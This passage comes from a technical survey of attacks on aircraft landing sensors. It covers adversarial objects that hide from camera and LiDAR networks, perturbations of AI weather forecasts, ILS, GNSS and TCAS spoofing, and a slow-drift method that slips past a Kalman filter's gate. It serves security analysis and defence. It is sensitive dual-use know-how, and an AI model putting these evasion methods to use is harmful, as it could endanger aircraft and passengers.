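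These networks did not use the camera and LiDAR as independent checks on each other. In Hallyburton and colleagues' attack, the camera had no information about the quantity that was wrong, and in Cheng and colleagues' attack, bad camera data outweighed good LiDAR data. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on self-driving vehicles, similarly finds that false LiDAR data's ability to cause a wrong position or a collision often depends on LiDAR dominating the fusion.

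### One object that both sensors miss

Processing camera and LiDAR data separately and combining only the final results would prevent bad camera data from affecting the LiDAR's result, but it does not help if the same object misleads both sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed such objects by slightly changing the shape of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car. Changing an object's shape alters both the camera image and the pattern of laser echoes, so the attacker does not need to coordinate two attacks.

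The researchers had white-box access to the detection networks in Apollo and in Autoware, another self-driving system. They adjusted each object's surface by a few centimetres to hide it from both the camera and LiDAR networks. They tested the objects in 100 recorded road scenes, usually 7 m ahead, and counted a success only if both networks missed the object. The attack succeeded 100% of the time for the cone and bench and at least 91% for the toy car. Random changes of about the same size worked only 8% of the time, so the objects were not simply too misshapen to recognise.

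The physical tests were small. The researchers first made a 75 cm cube and drove a car with a LiDAR around it. Apollo's LiDAR network detected the cube in one of 108 scans and an ordinary box in 84 of 99. They then tested the camera and LiDAR together by placing an altered cone, at about one-seventh scale, on a model road. The setup was equivalent to a full-sized cone a little over 3 m away. The camera and LiDAR networks both missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for a normal one every time.

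Defences helped only a little. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without making normal cones harder to detect, and retraining one camera network on altered objects reduced it to 69%. Cao and colleagues did not test networks that merge the sensors' information earlier, but an object that neither sensor's network recognises would probably be a problem for them too.

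Fusion made this attack harder to prepare because the attacker needed a three-dimensional object and knowledge of both networks, but objects designed for one pair of networks still fooled other pairs about 75% of the time. When both sensors miss an object, their outputs agree, so comparing them raises no alarm and the guidance is misleading.

### What changes when the ground is flat

Cars need to recognise objects they have never seen before, in places that keep changing. A landing aircraft usually has an easier task, because a runway or pad is nearly flat and has a known position and size. From a height *h*, a laser beam pointing at an angle α below the horizontal should reach level ground at a distance

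*d* = *h*/sin α

At a height of 20 m over flat ground, a LiDAR beam travels 20 m to the ground if it points straight down and 40 m if it points 30° below the horizontal. Every beam should give the same height, so a simple calculation can check the whole point cloud without a neural network.

Random false points are much easier to notice on a runway because its surface is smooth. Even the least random sensor scatters them by 1.5 m, which would make the runway look badly uneven. Some car-detection networks accept points scattered by tens of metres, but a flatness test would reject them.

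The attacker could still make the ground appear flat but lower than it is. To make a height of 20 m look like 22 m, the false return has to arrive 13 nanoseconds late for a beam pointing straight down and 27 nanoseconds late for one pointing 30° below horizontal. If every delay is right, the points fit the false height perfectly, just as PnP fits a false position when all four runway corners move together. But the attacker has to choose the pattern of false points, which was possible only on the VLP-16, and the pattern has to cover all the ground in view. A smaller pattern, like the one in the roadside experiments, leaves a step where the false ground meets the real ground. A radio altimeter's reading would also contradict the false height.

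A single-beam laser altimeter has no such protection, because it measures only one distance and so cannot check whether the ground is flat. Its main defence is that it points downwards, which makes it hard for someone standing to the side to shine a laser into it.

Knowing the ground in advance also helps against Cao and colleagues' altered objects. Their LiDAR still received echoes from the cube, but the network did not recognise them as an obstacle. A landing system can avoid an object without identifying it, since anything 75 cm high on a pad that should be empty is a reason to climb away. A simple height check would probably have found both the cube and the 1 m cone. The check is less useful in a field, where the helicopter has to tolerate bushes and uneven ground. It may also miss a small object that returns few points.

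Hiding an obstacle on a pad is harder if the system checks for the ground as well as for obstacles. An attack that removes a vehicle's LiDAR points leaves an area where the system finds no valid ground. If the system treats that area as unsafe, the attack causes loss of guidance instead of a collision. This also causes some unnecessary go-arounds, because standing water can reflect laser light away from the sensor and leave similar gaps.

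A camera can also check distance better at a runway than in Hallyburton and colleagues' tests, because it can use the runway's known width. An error in the LiDAR distance would go undetected only if it were smaller than the camera's own error. An unprepared landing site may have nothing of known size, in which case the camera loses this advantage.

These advantages depend on how the designers combine the sensors. A network that merges images and point clouds may not use the flatness of the ground or the known width of the runway predictably. Cheng and colleagues' road patches suggest that a pattern on the surface could disrupt such a network. Calculating a position from each sensor separately and comparing the two would preserve the check, but would probably lose some accuracy, since merged networks usually outperform either sensor alone.

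An attacker has much more time to target an air taxi than an airliner. An airliner at 140 knots covers 110 m, the longest range in the car experiments, in about 1.5 seconds. An air taxi that descends its last 100 m at 2 m/s takes 50 seconds and may be close to public buildings the whole time. The air taxi is therefore the more plausible target, but the 2025 and 2026 work described here is still mostly on cars and other ground vehicles. No published study appears to have tested LiDAR spoofing against an air taxi or a landing drone.

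## Weather radar and AI weather forecasts

Weather radar, like LiDAR, sends out pulses and times their echoes. The crew uses it to decide whether to fly into the weather ahead, not to find the runway, so a false radar picture would affect that decision rather than the estimated runway position. No one appears to have published an experimental attack on an airborne weather radar. The closest tested attack was on an AI weather forecast, and a false forecast could affect a flight hours before take-off.

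### How the radar detects rain and wind shear

An antenna in the aircraft's nose sweeps a narrow radio beam from side to side. Raindrops scatter much of the energy that hits them, and only a fraction returns to the antenna (Primm, *Troubleshooting Airborne Weather Radar*, 2003). The echo's delay gives the distance to the rain, and its strength shows how heavy the rain is. The display uses green, yellow and red for increasing hazard. The RDR-4B, a common airliner radar, covers 40° to either side and up to 320 nautical miles ahead, according to *Civil Applications*, a book chapter about the radar.

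The echo's frequency shows how fast the rain is moving towards or away from the aircraft:

Δ*f* = 2*v*/λ

Here *v* is the speed of the rain along the beam and λ is the wavelength, about 3.2 cm. Rain blowing towards the aircraft at 10 m/s raises the frequency by about 625 Hz, once the radar subtracts the effect of the aircraft's own speed.

The radar uses this shift to look for wind shear, a sudden change in wind over a short distance. The most dangerous kind is a microburst, a column of sinking air that spreads outwards when it reaches the ground. An aircraft that flies through one meets a headwind, then a downdraft, then a tailwind that reduces its lift close to the ground. On radar, a microburst appears as rain moving towards the aircraft on the near side and away from it on the far side.

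The standard measure of the danger is the F-factor:

*F* = (1/*g*)(d*W*/d*t*) − *w*/*V*

*W* is the tailwind, *w* the upward speed of the air, *V* the airspeed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. An *F* of 0.1 reduces the aircraft's performance as much as a 10% climb does. Honeywell, which makes these radars, says the system issues an alert when the wind shear passes a preset threshold.

The method needs something in the air to reflect the pulses. *Airborne Wind Shear Warning Systems* notes that the method does not work in dry conditions, and the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* warns that unusual echoes from the ground can hide a dangerous event. Even without an attacker, the lack of an alert does not mean the air ahead is safe.

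### What the crew does with the information

In cruise, pilots use the coloured display to steer around storms. Near the airport, they may wait for a storm to pass or divert.

Wind-shear alerts leave crews less room for judgement. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval for Aircraft Weather Radar Systems* (2016) describes three levels. An advisory puts only a symbol on the display. A caution adds an amber message and a sound, which may be a voice telling the crew to monitor the radar. On approach, a warning adds a red message and the words "Go Around, Windshear Ahead". According to the 737 MAX manual, the level depends on where the wind shear is, not how strong it is.

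The crew typically gets about a minute's notice, according to Airbus' *Understanding Windshear*. In an example from Honeywell, an airliner on final approach receives an alert at 1,200 ft, climbs at 1,000 ft per minute and enters the microburst 51 seconds later at 2,050 ft. The crew has that time to add power, retract the landing gear and adjust the flaps. *F* at that point is 0.286, equivalent to a 29% climb, which is more than a typical loaded airliner can manage, so the aircraft needs the extra height before it gets there.

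Under the FAA guidance, the system should block new cautions and warnings above 1,200 ft, and below 50 ft on final approach. On a 3° descent at 140 knots, this leaves about 93 seconds in which a new alert can sound. The segment covered by LARD 2.0's runway images falls entirely within that period, so a false alert could interrupt a camera-guided approach anywhere in that segment.

### Why a false picture would not move the touchdown point

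The FAA guidance covers using the radar for weather, turbulence, wind shear, other atmospheric hazards and ground mapping, but not for steering an aircraft to a runway. Ground mapping shows large features such as coastlines. A typical 76 cm airliner antenna produces a beam about 3° wide at this wavelength. At 3 km, the beam is nearly 160 m across, about three times the width of a 50 m runway, so the radar is poorly suited to measuring a small sideways error.

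The radar's output goes to a display and an alerting system and is not used to calculate the aircraft's position. A false storm could cause a detour or a diversion, and a false wind-shear warning would cause a go-around. Neither false reading would change where the aircraft touched down if it did land.

Hiding real weather would be more dangerous, because the crew might continue into a storm or a microburst. Most airliners also have a separate reactive system that detects wind shear from the aircraft's own motion and airspeed. This system would still work during an attack on the radar, but it alerts the crew only when the aircraft is already in the wind shear, so they would lose the radar's minute of warning.

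### Documented interference

Other transmitters already interfere with weather radars by accident. Duncan Aviation, a maintenance company, lists ground radars and other aircraft's weather radars among the sources. According to a Honeywell manual quoted by another user in lion-g's forum thread *Primary Radar Beams on A/C weather Radar Returns*, a continuous signal from a military radar, a jammer or a satellite uplink appears as a wedge 3° to 5° wide. The wedge runs from close to the aircraft to the edge of the display and may be any colour from green to red.

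The interference appears as a wedge because the radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. A continuous signal arrives at every possible delay, so it fills every distance in the direction of the transmitter. A pilot can usually recognise the wedge as interference, but it still hides any real storm in that direction.

RTCA's *Summary of the 37th SC-230 Plenary* (2024) describes an industry standards committee's plan to study interference with weather radar by raising the interference in steps until the radar no longer met its performance standard. An Airbus representative had not heard of any major effects so far, but the committee was more concerned about future mobile networks in nearby frequency bands.

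Members struggled to agree on what should count as a failure. One suggested that interference must not look like weather or hide weather for more than a set time. Another warned that a strong signal outside the radar's band could change the receiver's sensitivity. This would be worse than a wedge on the display, because a storm could fade from the picture with no sign that the radar was impaired.

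Interference from unlicensed 5 GHz devices has also affected the ground-based radars that warn airports of wind shear. The FAA learned of this interference in early 2009, and *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2010) investigated it.

### The missing attack experiments

These cases show that unwanted signals reach the receiver, but none involved someone trying to fake a convincing storm. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a demonstration of an adversarial perturbation against an airborne weather radar. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022) compares research on about 30 aircraft systems and networks, but does not include weather radar. Researchers have studied attacks on other cockpit systems; *Safety vs. Security* (2019), for example, did so with pilots in a simulator.

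This lack of evidence does not show that the radars are safe. Armed forces have long used false echoes to deceive radars, so the basic idea is sound. Imitating a microburst would be harder than producing a wedge, because the false echoes would need the right pattern of movement at each distance. It is unknown how well current radars would reject such a signal. The FAA guidance asks manufacturers to test wind-shear detection near busy roads, taxiing aircraft and dense buildings, and to check that it rejects interference from other radar signals. These disturbances are accidental, and the taxiing experiments showed that a deliberately chosen disturbance can be much worse than a random one.

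It is also unclear whether any radar in service uses machine learning. The FAA guidance does not mention it, and the preset threshold Honeywell describes does not require it. If a radar has no neural network, an attacker has to imitate the echoes of real weather.

### Creating false extremes in an AI forecast

AI weather models use neural networks, which can be attacked. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that outperformed the best traditional system for forecasts several days ahead. The version they tested represents the world's weather as more than five million values on a grid of 65,160 points. GenCast starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a forecast for the next 12 hours, then uses that forecast to produce the following one.

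The attack makes small changes, *δ*, to the two most recent states of the atmosphere, *X*ₜ and *X*ₜ₋₁, and solves

minimise over *δ*: *L*( *f*( *X*ₜ + *δ*ₜ, *X*ₜ₋₁ + *δ*ₜ₋₁ ) )

where *f* is the forecasting model and *L* measures how far the forecast is from the one the attacker wants. The changes to each variable must average zero and stay below a set size. GenCast's refinement has too many steps for an attacker to calculate a gradient through all of them, so the researchers approximated it with two.

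They chose 100 cities and random dates in 2022, and tried to create a false forecast of extreme weather two days ahead. An extreme had to exceed the 99th percentile of the largest yearly departures from normal.

| Forecast quantity | Added noise needed for a false extreme | Average increase with 0.25% added noise | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
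| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6°C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

The detection figures are for the smallest change that produced an extreme forecast. An extra 30.7 m/s of wind is about 60 knots, well above the crosswind in which an airliner can land.

The attack adds a tiny amount of noise to nearly every value in the grid. The paper's summary describes it as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which suggests that the attacker edits fewer than one reading in a thousand, but in the method the percentage is the amount of noise relative to the data's normal error. Imgrund and colleagues set the limit at 0.25% because they estimate that one satellite, out of about 100 that supply data, could have at least that much influence.

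The attack could also hide real events. It removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from the forecast for the target area, and the altered forecast plausibly showed the storm weakening over the sea. It also moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. When used to hide the 2006 European heat wave, it lowered the forecast temperatures too much, to between 5°C and 10°C around the North Sea in summer, which a forecaster would probably question.

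### Detection and access

The detection test checked whether the data contained more noise than usual. It assumed that the normal amount of noise was constant and known exactly, which gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. Even so, it detected at most about 3% of the attacks. The same test detected two older attack methods more than 95% of the time in five of six cases.

Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they tested only the total amount of noise, not its pattern. They acknowledge that a check for physically inconsistent values might do better. Comparing the AI forecast with a traditional one could also help. They object that a disagreement between the two would not prove an attack, but an airline could still load extra fuel without that proof.

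This attack was digital, so it has no physical range. It was also white-box, meaning it required access to the model's internals, which are public for GenCast and many of its competitors. An attacker with only black-box access would need 500 days to run even 1,000 trials if the forecasting centre ran the model every 12 hours.

Changing the data is harder. Imgrund and colleagues edited the finished grid directly, but someone who controlled a satellite could change only its readings, which the forecasting centre then combines with readings from many other sources. The researchers did not test whether the changes would survive this process. The attacker would also have to keep altering the readings as new forecasts replaced the old ones. Anyone able to do this would probably be a state or a satellite operator.

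### A later attack on a different model

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used white-box access, but they attacked FourCastNet, which does not build its forecasts from random noise. They tried to make a 24-hour forecast resemble the weather expected five days ahead. This worked well when they changed only the temperature data, across the whole world. When they limited the changes to an area of South America, the forecast there changed but did not match the target, possibly because the model mixes in information from surrounding areas.

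The changes were also less subtle than the paper suggests. Arif and colleagues report that the changes were 0.565 times the size of ordinary random noise for the global attack and 0.105 times for the local one. But that noise covers all 20 variables across the world, while the attacks altered only temperature. At the points the attacks altered, the changes were about 2.5 times the size of the noise for the global attack and twice its size for the local one. The study did not test whether the attacks could be detected, so it supports the finding that AI forecasts are vulnerable but not that an attack would go unnoticed.

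*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes attacks that create false cyclone tracks. In *FABLE* (2025), Deng, Galib and colleagues make local changes to rain and temperature forecasts. They point out that Imgrund and colleagues' method works only on models of GenCast's type. An attacker using it would therefore have to know which kind of model a forecasting centre uses.

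### How a false forecast reaches a flight

Airline staff use forecasts to choose a route, alternate airports and the amount of fuel, usually a few hours before departure. A false storm in the forecast could make them cancel the flight or plan a longer route. If the forecast hid a real storm, the aircraft could have less fuel for a detour. Forecasts can also reach the crew in flight. Habler and colleagues list two radio data services that carry weather information to the cockpit.

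The radar would still show the real storm, because it measures the rain directly. An attacker would probably have to falsify both the forecast and the radar data to send an aircraft into a storm without warning, and the two attacks require almost entirely different methods.

The published attacks may also be less effective against the short-range forecasts that matter for most flights. Small errors in a forecast grow with time, and Imgrund and colleagues allowed at least two days for theirs to grow. An attack on a six-hour forecast would probably need larger changes, which are easier to detect. The GenCast grid also cannot represent a microburst, because its points are up to 111 km apart and a microburst is at most about 4 km across.

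A false forecast of clear skies would matter more to an aircraft that depends on a camera to land, because the aircraft could set off for an airport covered in fog. The airport's own weather reports should reveal the fog before the approach begins, but the aircraft then needs enough fuel to reach somewhere clear.

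## Spoofed landing radio signals and cross-checks between sensors

An airliner with a landing camera would still have an ILS receiver, a GNSS receiver and an inertial unit, and its designers would use them to check the camera's position estimates. These checks are much less useful if an attacker can spoof the other sensors too. Researchers have spoofed ILS receivers in a laboratory, and airliners encounter jammed or false satellite signals every day.

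### How a false ILS signal moves the touchdown point

The ILS antenna that provides left-right guidance, called the localizer, transmits two tones, at 90 Hz and 150 Hz. The 90 Hz tone is stronger to the left of the centreline and the 150 Hz tone is stronger to the right. The receiver calculates the difference in depth of modulation,

DDM = *m*₉₀ − *m*₁₅₀

where each *m* measures how strongly one tone varies the radio signal. A DDM of zero means that the aircraft is on the centreline. The descent beam works the same way, with one tone stronger above the correct path and the other stronger below it. Nothing in either signal proves who sent it.

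In *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019) sent a false signal stronger than the real one. Because a receiver follows the strongest signal, this let them choose the DDM, and so the position that the instruments showed. A fixed false reading would look suspicious because it would not change when the aircraft turned. Their system therefore tracked the aircraft and kept adjusting the signal, so the instruments behaved normally while guiding the aircraft along the wrong line.

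Researchers connected handheld aviation receivers to the X-Plane flight simulator, whose autopilot made five landings for each false course. A course error of 0.5° moved the touchdown point about 18 m sideways, 1° moved it about 35 m, and 1.5° about 52 m. On a 50 m wide runway, the smallest shift leaves the aircraft near the edge, and the other two put it off the runway.

The researchers also made the descent path 0.1° too shallow, and the aircraft landed almost 800 m beyond the touchdown zone. The angle alone would not explain this, because two paths that meet the ground at the same point and differ by 0.1° are only 1.7 m apart in height 1 km from that point. The overshoot may have had more to do with how the spoofing system or the simulated autopilot behaved near the ground.

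Spoofing the instrument landing system (ILS) is a black-box attack that needs no access to the aircraft. The false guidance can mislead without an obvious sign of failure, since Sathaye and colleagues saw no abrupt changes in the readings. Airliners compare two or three ILS receivers during automatic landings, but this would not reveal the attack because all of them would receive the same false signal.

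The test had important limits. The receivers were 2 m from the transmitter in a shielded laboratory, so the experiment does not show at what range the attack would work. The researchers did not use an airliner's receivers or antennas, and the simulator gave them the aircraft's exact position. They asked a licensed pilot to fly approaches with their set-up and give feedback, but they measured only automatic landings.

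### What a camera or GPS could detect

A working camera should easily reveal this attack. The sideways shifts match a false course that pivots about 2 km beyond the touchdown point, roughly where a localizer antenna stands. A 0.5° course error would put the aircraft about 44 m off the centreline at 3 km from touchdown. That offset would span about 108 pixels in the 25 mm example camera described earlier and 13 pixels in a typical LARD 2.0 image.

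In fog, however, neither the camera nor the crew can see the runway. Sathaye and colleagues are most concerned about approaches in which the crew may descend to 15 m before they have to see the runway. At 140 knots on a 3° path, an aircraft at that height is 4 seconds from the ground. On a basic ILS approach the limit is 60 m, which leaves about 16 seconds.

GPS works in fog, but Sathaye and colleagues consider it an insufficient fallback because an attacker can also spoof it. Encrypting the signals would only partly prevent this. A receiver works out its position from the signals' arrival times, so an attacker could record genuine signals and replay them with chosen delays. A delay of 100 nanoseconds adds 30 m to the measured distance from a satellite.

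The researchers did not test a combined attack, and GPS still has some value as a check despite their argument. An attacker would have to keep the false GPS position consistent with the false ILS course throughout the approach, which is harder than spoofing either one alone. Jamming GPS would be simpler and would remove the check, but the crew would know it was gone.

### How often aircraft lose or receive false GNSS signals

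Most of the available counts come from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses data that aircraft record automatically. It gives the following rates of GPS signal loss:

| Year | Losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
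| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

A flight can lose the signal more than once, so the 2025 figure does not mean that 5.7% of flights lost GPS. The data also do not yet identify spoofing, which can give an aircraft a false position without any loss of signal.

Spoofing figures depend on crew reports. IATA (2026) says reports of spoofing rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of jamming by 67%. Recorded signal losses rose by 43% over the same period, so some of the increase in reports may reflect greater awareness. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which summarises an Aviation Week article. The same summary quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, but does not explain its basis.

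Interference is far more common in some regions. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* describes a report by Sweden and five neighbouring countries on the first four months of 2025. In April, interference affected more than 27% of flights in the region, and the six countries traced it to sources in Russia. Interference also occurs far from any war. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) reports that a GPS disruption on 9 November 2026 affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby airspace.

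US figures may be less complete. *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) describes an audit that found the FAA does not continuously monitor for jamming that affects aviation communications.

Few of these events are attempts to make an airliner miss a runway. IATA says that armed forces cause most of the serious deliberate interference, and airliners are usually not the target. But the effects can last until landing. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover after interference. An airliner at cruising speed covers about 400 km in that time, so it can arrive at an airport with no interference and still have unusable GPS.

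EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will continue for the foreseeable future. A new receiver standard, expected to go through consultation in 2026 or 2027, would require receivers to recover once they leave the affected area. Until better equipment is available, the plan relies on older radio aids, including ILS, as backups. This makes sense against the interference airlines face now, since hardly any of it targets ILS, but it would give less protection against someone deliberately attacking a landing.

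### False aircraft near Washington

A false alert from the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) can interrupt a landing, even though TCAS does not guide aircraft to the runway. TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft and works out their distance from how quickly they reply. If it detects a likely collision, it tells the crew to climb or descend. The crew must follow this instruction even if air traffic control has told them otherwise.

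In *Unknown Target*, presented in February 2026, Longo, Ratto and colleagues studied how a ground transmitter could imitate a nearby aircraft. A reply that arrives one microsecond early makes the false aircraft appear 150 m closer. In a shielded enclosure, their equipment replied early enough to reduce the apparent distance by about 1.9 km. They measured only the timing of the replies and did not trigger an alert in a TCAS unit, although Longo and others had triggered one in earlier work with a different type of signal.

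Their more important evidence comes from outside the laboratory. On 1 March 2025, TCAS alerts involving ten aircraft disrupted landings at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport for about three hours. Eight crews reported instructions to descend, and three of those aircraft broke off their approaches. No crew saw another aircraft, and controllers saw nothing on radar.

The affected aircraft broadcast 110 messages about the apparent intruder. Nearly all put it at 2,300 ft, at a median distance of 370 m. Longo and colleagues drew a circle around each aircraft at the reported distance. The circles did not cross at one point, as they would have if the intruder had been stationary and the distances correct. A real aircraft that followed eight airliners so closely should have been visible. The researchers therefore conclude that the most likely source was a ground transmitter that made itself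 appear closer than it was. Their method for locating the source put it about 900 m from the centre of a restricted area near the approach path.

Longo and colleagues describe the event as consistent with a deliberate cyberattack, but they also cite a letter in which a US House committee says the FAA traced the interference to Secret Service counter-drone equipment. This makes a hostile attack much less likely. The incident is still good evidence that a signal from the ground can create a false aircraft and cause real go-arounds, which US authorities had considered unlikely outside a laboratory.

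### How a filter rejects a bad measurement

The standard way to check one sensor against others is to predict its next measurement. A Kalman filter takes its last position estimate, adds the aircraft's measured motion, and calculates what the camera should report next. The gap between the camera's measurement *z* and the prediction *ẑ* is

ν = *z* − *ẑ*

The filter also keeps a matrix *S* that describes how large this gap should normally be, given the expected errors in the prediction and the measurement. The test statistic is

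*d*² = νᵀ *S*⁻¹ ν

and the filter rejects the measurement if *d*² exceeds a threshold, known as the gate. For a single quantity, such as sideways position, *d*² is just (ν/σ)², where σ is the normal spread of the gap. A threshold of 9 rejects any gap larger than 3σ. If σ is 1 m, the gate is 3 m.

With ordinary random errors, this gate would reject about 0.27% of good measurements. A camera supplying ten position estimates a second would lose about two during an 80-second approach, so a single rejection cannot be a reason to go around.

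When the filter accepts a measurement, it moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + *K*ν

The gain, *K*, is the fraction of the gap that the filter corrects at each step.

If an attack suddenly shifts the camera's position estimate by 10 m, the gap is far outside the gate and the filter ignores the camera. If the error instead starts at zero and grows by 0.05 m per frame, each new gap is 0.9 times the previous one plus 0.05 m. The gap levels off at 0.5 m, where the filter corrects 0.05 m per frame, the same amount the attack adds.

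| Frames | Time | Camera error | Gap | Error in the filter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 s | 0.5 m | 0.33 m | 0.2 m |
| 50 | 5 s | 2.5 m | 0.50 m | 2.1 m |
| 100 | 10 s | 5 m | 0.50 m | 4.6 m |
| 200 | 20 s | 10 m | 0.50 m | about 9.5 m |

The gap never gets near 3 m, yet after 20 seconds the estimate is off by about 9.5 m. The gate limits how fast the error can grow, but not how large it can become. At the same rate, the error would reach 25 m, half the width of the runway, in about 51 seconds.

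Averaging the gaps would catch this attack. Random gaps should average close to zero, and with a spread of 1 m, the average of 36 independent gaps has an uncertainty of about 0.17 m. A steady gap of 0.5 m is three times that, so the attack would be detectable in less than four seconds. An attacker could slow the drift to 0.1 m/s. Detecting the resulting 0.1 m gap with the same confidence would take 90 seconds, which is longer than the approach. But in 80 seconds the aircraft would move only 8 m off the centreline and would still land on the runway.

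These times are optimistic because successive camera errors are not independent, as the shadows in the taxiing tests showed. A practical test would need a looser threshold to avoid frequent false alarms.

### Would the inertial unit expose the drift?

An error that grows by 0.05 m per frame at ten frames a second is a drift of 0.5 m/s. If the autopilot follows the false estimate, the aircraft moves sideways at about that speed while the camera shows it on the centreline. The inertial unit measures the acceleration that started the movement, so its estimate of sideways velocity differs from the camera's by about 0.5 m/s.

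A typical airliner's inertial unit drifts by about 1 nautical mile an hour without outside correction, which is also 0.5 m/s. A filter that compares only the two speeds therefore cannot distinguish the attack from an ordinary inertial error. Many navigation filters continually estimate and correct the inertial unit's errors, so they might use the false camera data to adjust an inertial unit that was right.

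The inertial unit is much more useful if the system has measured its drift shortly before the attack. In a good unit, the speed error varies over a cycle of about 84 minutes, so it barely changes in 20 seconds. Suppose a comparison with GNSS before the approach establishes the sideways speed to within 0.1 m/s. After 20 seconds, the inertial position is uncertain by about 2 m, while the attack has shifted the camera's position estimate by 10 m. The system can detect that difference, provided it does not use the camera to recalibrate the inertial unit during those 20 seconds.

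An airliner's inertial unit can therefore reveal this attack, but only with a recent and trustworthy calibration. If GNSS has been unusable for the past half hour, or has supplied a false position, the system may not have one. ILS could provide the calibration instead if the runway has ILS and nobody is spoofing it.

A small drone has less protection because the accelerometer in a cheap inertial unit can easily be off by 0.005 g, or about 0.05 m/s². Over 20 seconds, that error alone shifts the position estimate by 10 m, as much as the attack does.

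### When several sensors share a weakness

When two sensors disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which sensor is at fault. A third sensor can help identify the faulty one if it does not share a weakness with either of the others. The number of sensors is therefore a poor guide to safety. Two ILS receivers can fail together, and a camera and a LiDAR did so when one object fooled the neural networks that processed their data.

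Many systems that appear separate rely on GNSS. According to IATA, interference can cause false terrain warnings or suppress real ones, shift the terrain display, make the aircraft broadcast a false position and disable TCAS. It can also disable the system that warns of a runway overrun. The EASA and EUROCONTROL plan adds that severe interference has disrupted the flights that calibrate ground-based radio aids, so a long-lasting GNSS problem could eventually affect these backups too.

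At an airport with parallel runways, a landing camera may similarly rely on GNSS to tell which runway is in view. A false position could then make it match correctly detected corners to the wrong runway. The image would look normal, so a check that uses only the image might miss the error.

The camera, ILS and inertial unit are a better combination because they depend on light, radio and the aircraft's own motion, so an attacker would need a different method for each. There is also no obvious way to falsify the inertial unit's readings from the ground. But fog makes the camera unusable, and many runways have no ILS. At the small airports where camera guidance would be most useful, the only sensors left to compare may be GNSS and an inertial unit that GNSS has calibrated.

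### How pilots responded to false instruments

The crew is the last check on an airliner today. *Safety vs. Security* and *A View from the Cockpit*, a 2020 version of the same study by Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, tested how well this check works. In a simulator, thirty pilots qualified to fly the Airbus A320 each made a practice flight and then three flights with attacks. The captains had a median of 19 years' commercial experience and the most junior first officers 4.5 years.

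The attacks were a false terrain warning at about 500 ft, a series of up to ten false TCAS alerts, and a false ILS descent path that led to the far end of the runway. The researchers created these effects in software, so the study tests how the pilots reacted, not whether the radio attacks would work.

| Attack | Main response |
|---|---|
| False terrain warning | 20 of 30 went around on the first approach; 12 eventually switched the system off |
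| False TCAS alerts | 26 of 30 turned off its climb and descend instructions; 11 of them switched it off entirely |
| False descent path | 26 of 30 went around; 4 continued by eye and landed |

The pilots' response to the false descent path is the most relevant to a landing camera. The path was 107 m too high, and lights beside the runway also showed the pilots that they were too high. Most recognised that something was wrong and took the safe option of going around, at an average height of 930 ft and about a minute before touchdown.

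They were less successful at finding a source they could trust. After going around, 18 of the 26 pilots switched to a signal that an attacker could also have spoofed. Nine of them chose an approach based on GPS, eight used the ILS for left-right guidance only, and one used another radio beacon. Of the other eight pilots, six flew the second approach by eye and two asked a controller to guide them by radar.

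In *Safety vs. Security*, pilots obeyed an average of 4.5 false TCAS instructions before turning the instructions off, and many said that the alerts distracted them or added too much work. An attacker who cannot produce a convincing false position might still lead a crew to turn off the system that would have detected a real danger. A camera check could have the same problem, because a tight gate catches smaller errors but raises more false alarms, and a crew that has seen several may ignore a real alarm.

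The study probably overstates how well pilots would detect a real attack. The participants knew it was about cyberattacks, and the weather was good enough for several to land by eye. Some said the false descent path would be harder to recognise during an automatic landing in poor visibility. The false path was also far from the real one. Sathaye and colleagues' smallest sideways shift was 18 m at touchdown, and neither study measured whether pilots would notice such a small shift in time. However, each participant flew alone on a desktop simulator with unfamiliar controls, and a full crew might have done better.

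On a clear day, a pilot is a valuable check on a landing camera, because a pattern designed to fool a neural network may not fool a person looking at the same runway. In fog, or if the only pilot is incapacitated, the aircraft has to detect the camera's errors itself.

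## Checking the runway's geometry during the approach

A landing system can also check the camera without a second sensor, because its database holds the runway's real dimensions. If the corners the network predicts form a shape that the runway could not have from any viewpoint, at least one corner is wrong.

Romeo Valentin and colleagues at Stanford and Airbus based a check on this idea in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025). They adapted it from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which aircraft GPS receivers use to detect faulty satellite signals. A GPS receiver solves for four unknowns (three position coordinates and its clock error), so four satellites are enough to fix a position. The signal from a fifth should agree with that position, and a disagreement indicates a fault. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based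 Pose Estimation* (2026), Olivia Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and others extended the runway check to calculate how large an error could go undetected.

### From four corners to a pass or fail

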